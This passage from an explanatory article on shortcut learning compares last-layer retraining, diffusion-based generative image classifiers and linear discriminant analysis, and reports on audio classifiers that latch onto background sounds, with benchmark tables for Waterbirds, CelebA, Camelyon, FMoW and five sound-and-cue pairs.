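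Some later studies reported gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both sets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining the last layer helped significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds, one earlier gain came from using the official validation data, which has more mismatched pictures than the training data. The method is therefore mainly a way to balance the groups with little computation, and a developer still needs enough examples in which the cue is misleading.

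Those examples also have to resemble the images the classifier will later be used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that last-layer retraining did much worse on coloured digits when the pictures within the smallest group also changed.

### Generative image classifiers

Li and colleagues, who built the generative classifier for online comments, also tested the idea on images with diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible label. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error. As with text, the model has to learn the whole input, including the bird.

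The table gives accuracy on the four image datasets. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the figures are for the worst group. Camelyon's training images are tissue images from three hospitals, and the figure is for images from a fourth. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years, and the figure is for the worst region in later years.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Class-balanced classifier | Generative classifier |
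|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |

The gain on Waterbirds is striking, but the comparison leaves out the strongest alternatives. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and used no group labels, so the classifier in the middle column balances only the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with a pretrained network and a small labeled set. The generative model had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest ordinary network, although larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CelebA's usual test data, the generative model was slightly worse than the ordinary classifier (91.2% against 92.4%). Li and colleagues also say that running such classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation.

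Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that describes each class by a bell curve. Linear discriminant analysis weights a feature by the distance between the class averages divided by the variance within a class, so it can help when the intended feature varies little within each class. Suppose the cue is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Its class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4. The intended feature has class averages of 1 and −1. If its standard deviation is 0.15, its weight is 2/0.0225 = 89, and the cue hardly matters. If its standard deviation is 0.6, its weight is only 2/0.36 = 5.6, and the classifier gets about 37% of the examples wrong when the cue is misleading.

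The generative method favours features that vary little within a class, whether or not they are the intended ones. In the researchers' simulations, it did better than logistic regression when they were and worse when they were not. This may be one reason Kasa and colleagues found no such advantage on text.

### Background sounds

Sound recordings have backgrounds too. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they selected training clips that also contained a particular second sound, which was absent from the other classes' clips. They also trained a comparison classifier on clips without the second sound.

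The scores below are the average of recall for the target sound and recall for everything else, so chance is 0.5.

| Target and cue | Trained and tested with the cue | Trained with the cue, tested without | Trained and tested without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.899 |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.856 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.762 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.807 |
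| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 |

Removing the cue lowered the score significantly in four of the five cases, all but the dog and clock, so the classifiers had learned those four cues. Only the liquid classifier came close to chance. The comparison classifier scored 0.829 on the same clips, so the sound of liquid was recognisable without speech.

The other drops partly reflect differences between the clips, because birds were easier to recognise in the windy ones. Even the classifier that had never learned to use wind scored 0.845 on the windy clips and 0.762 on the others, a difference almost half the size of the 0.176 drop in the table. Each test set also had only about 50 clips per class, so the smaller differences are uncertain.
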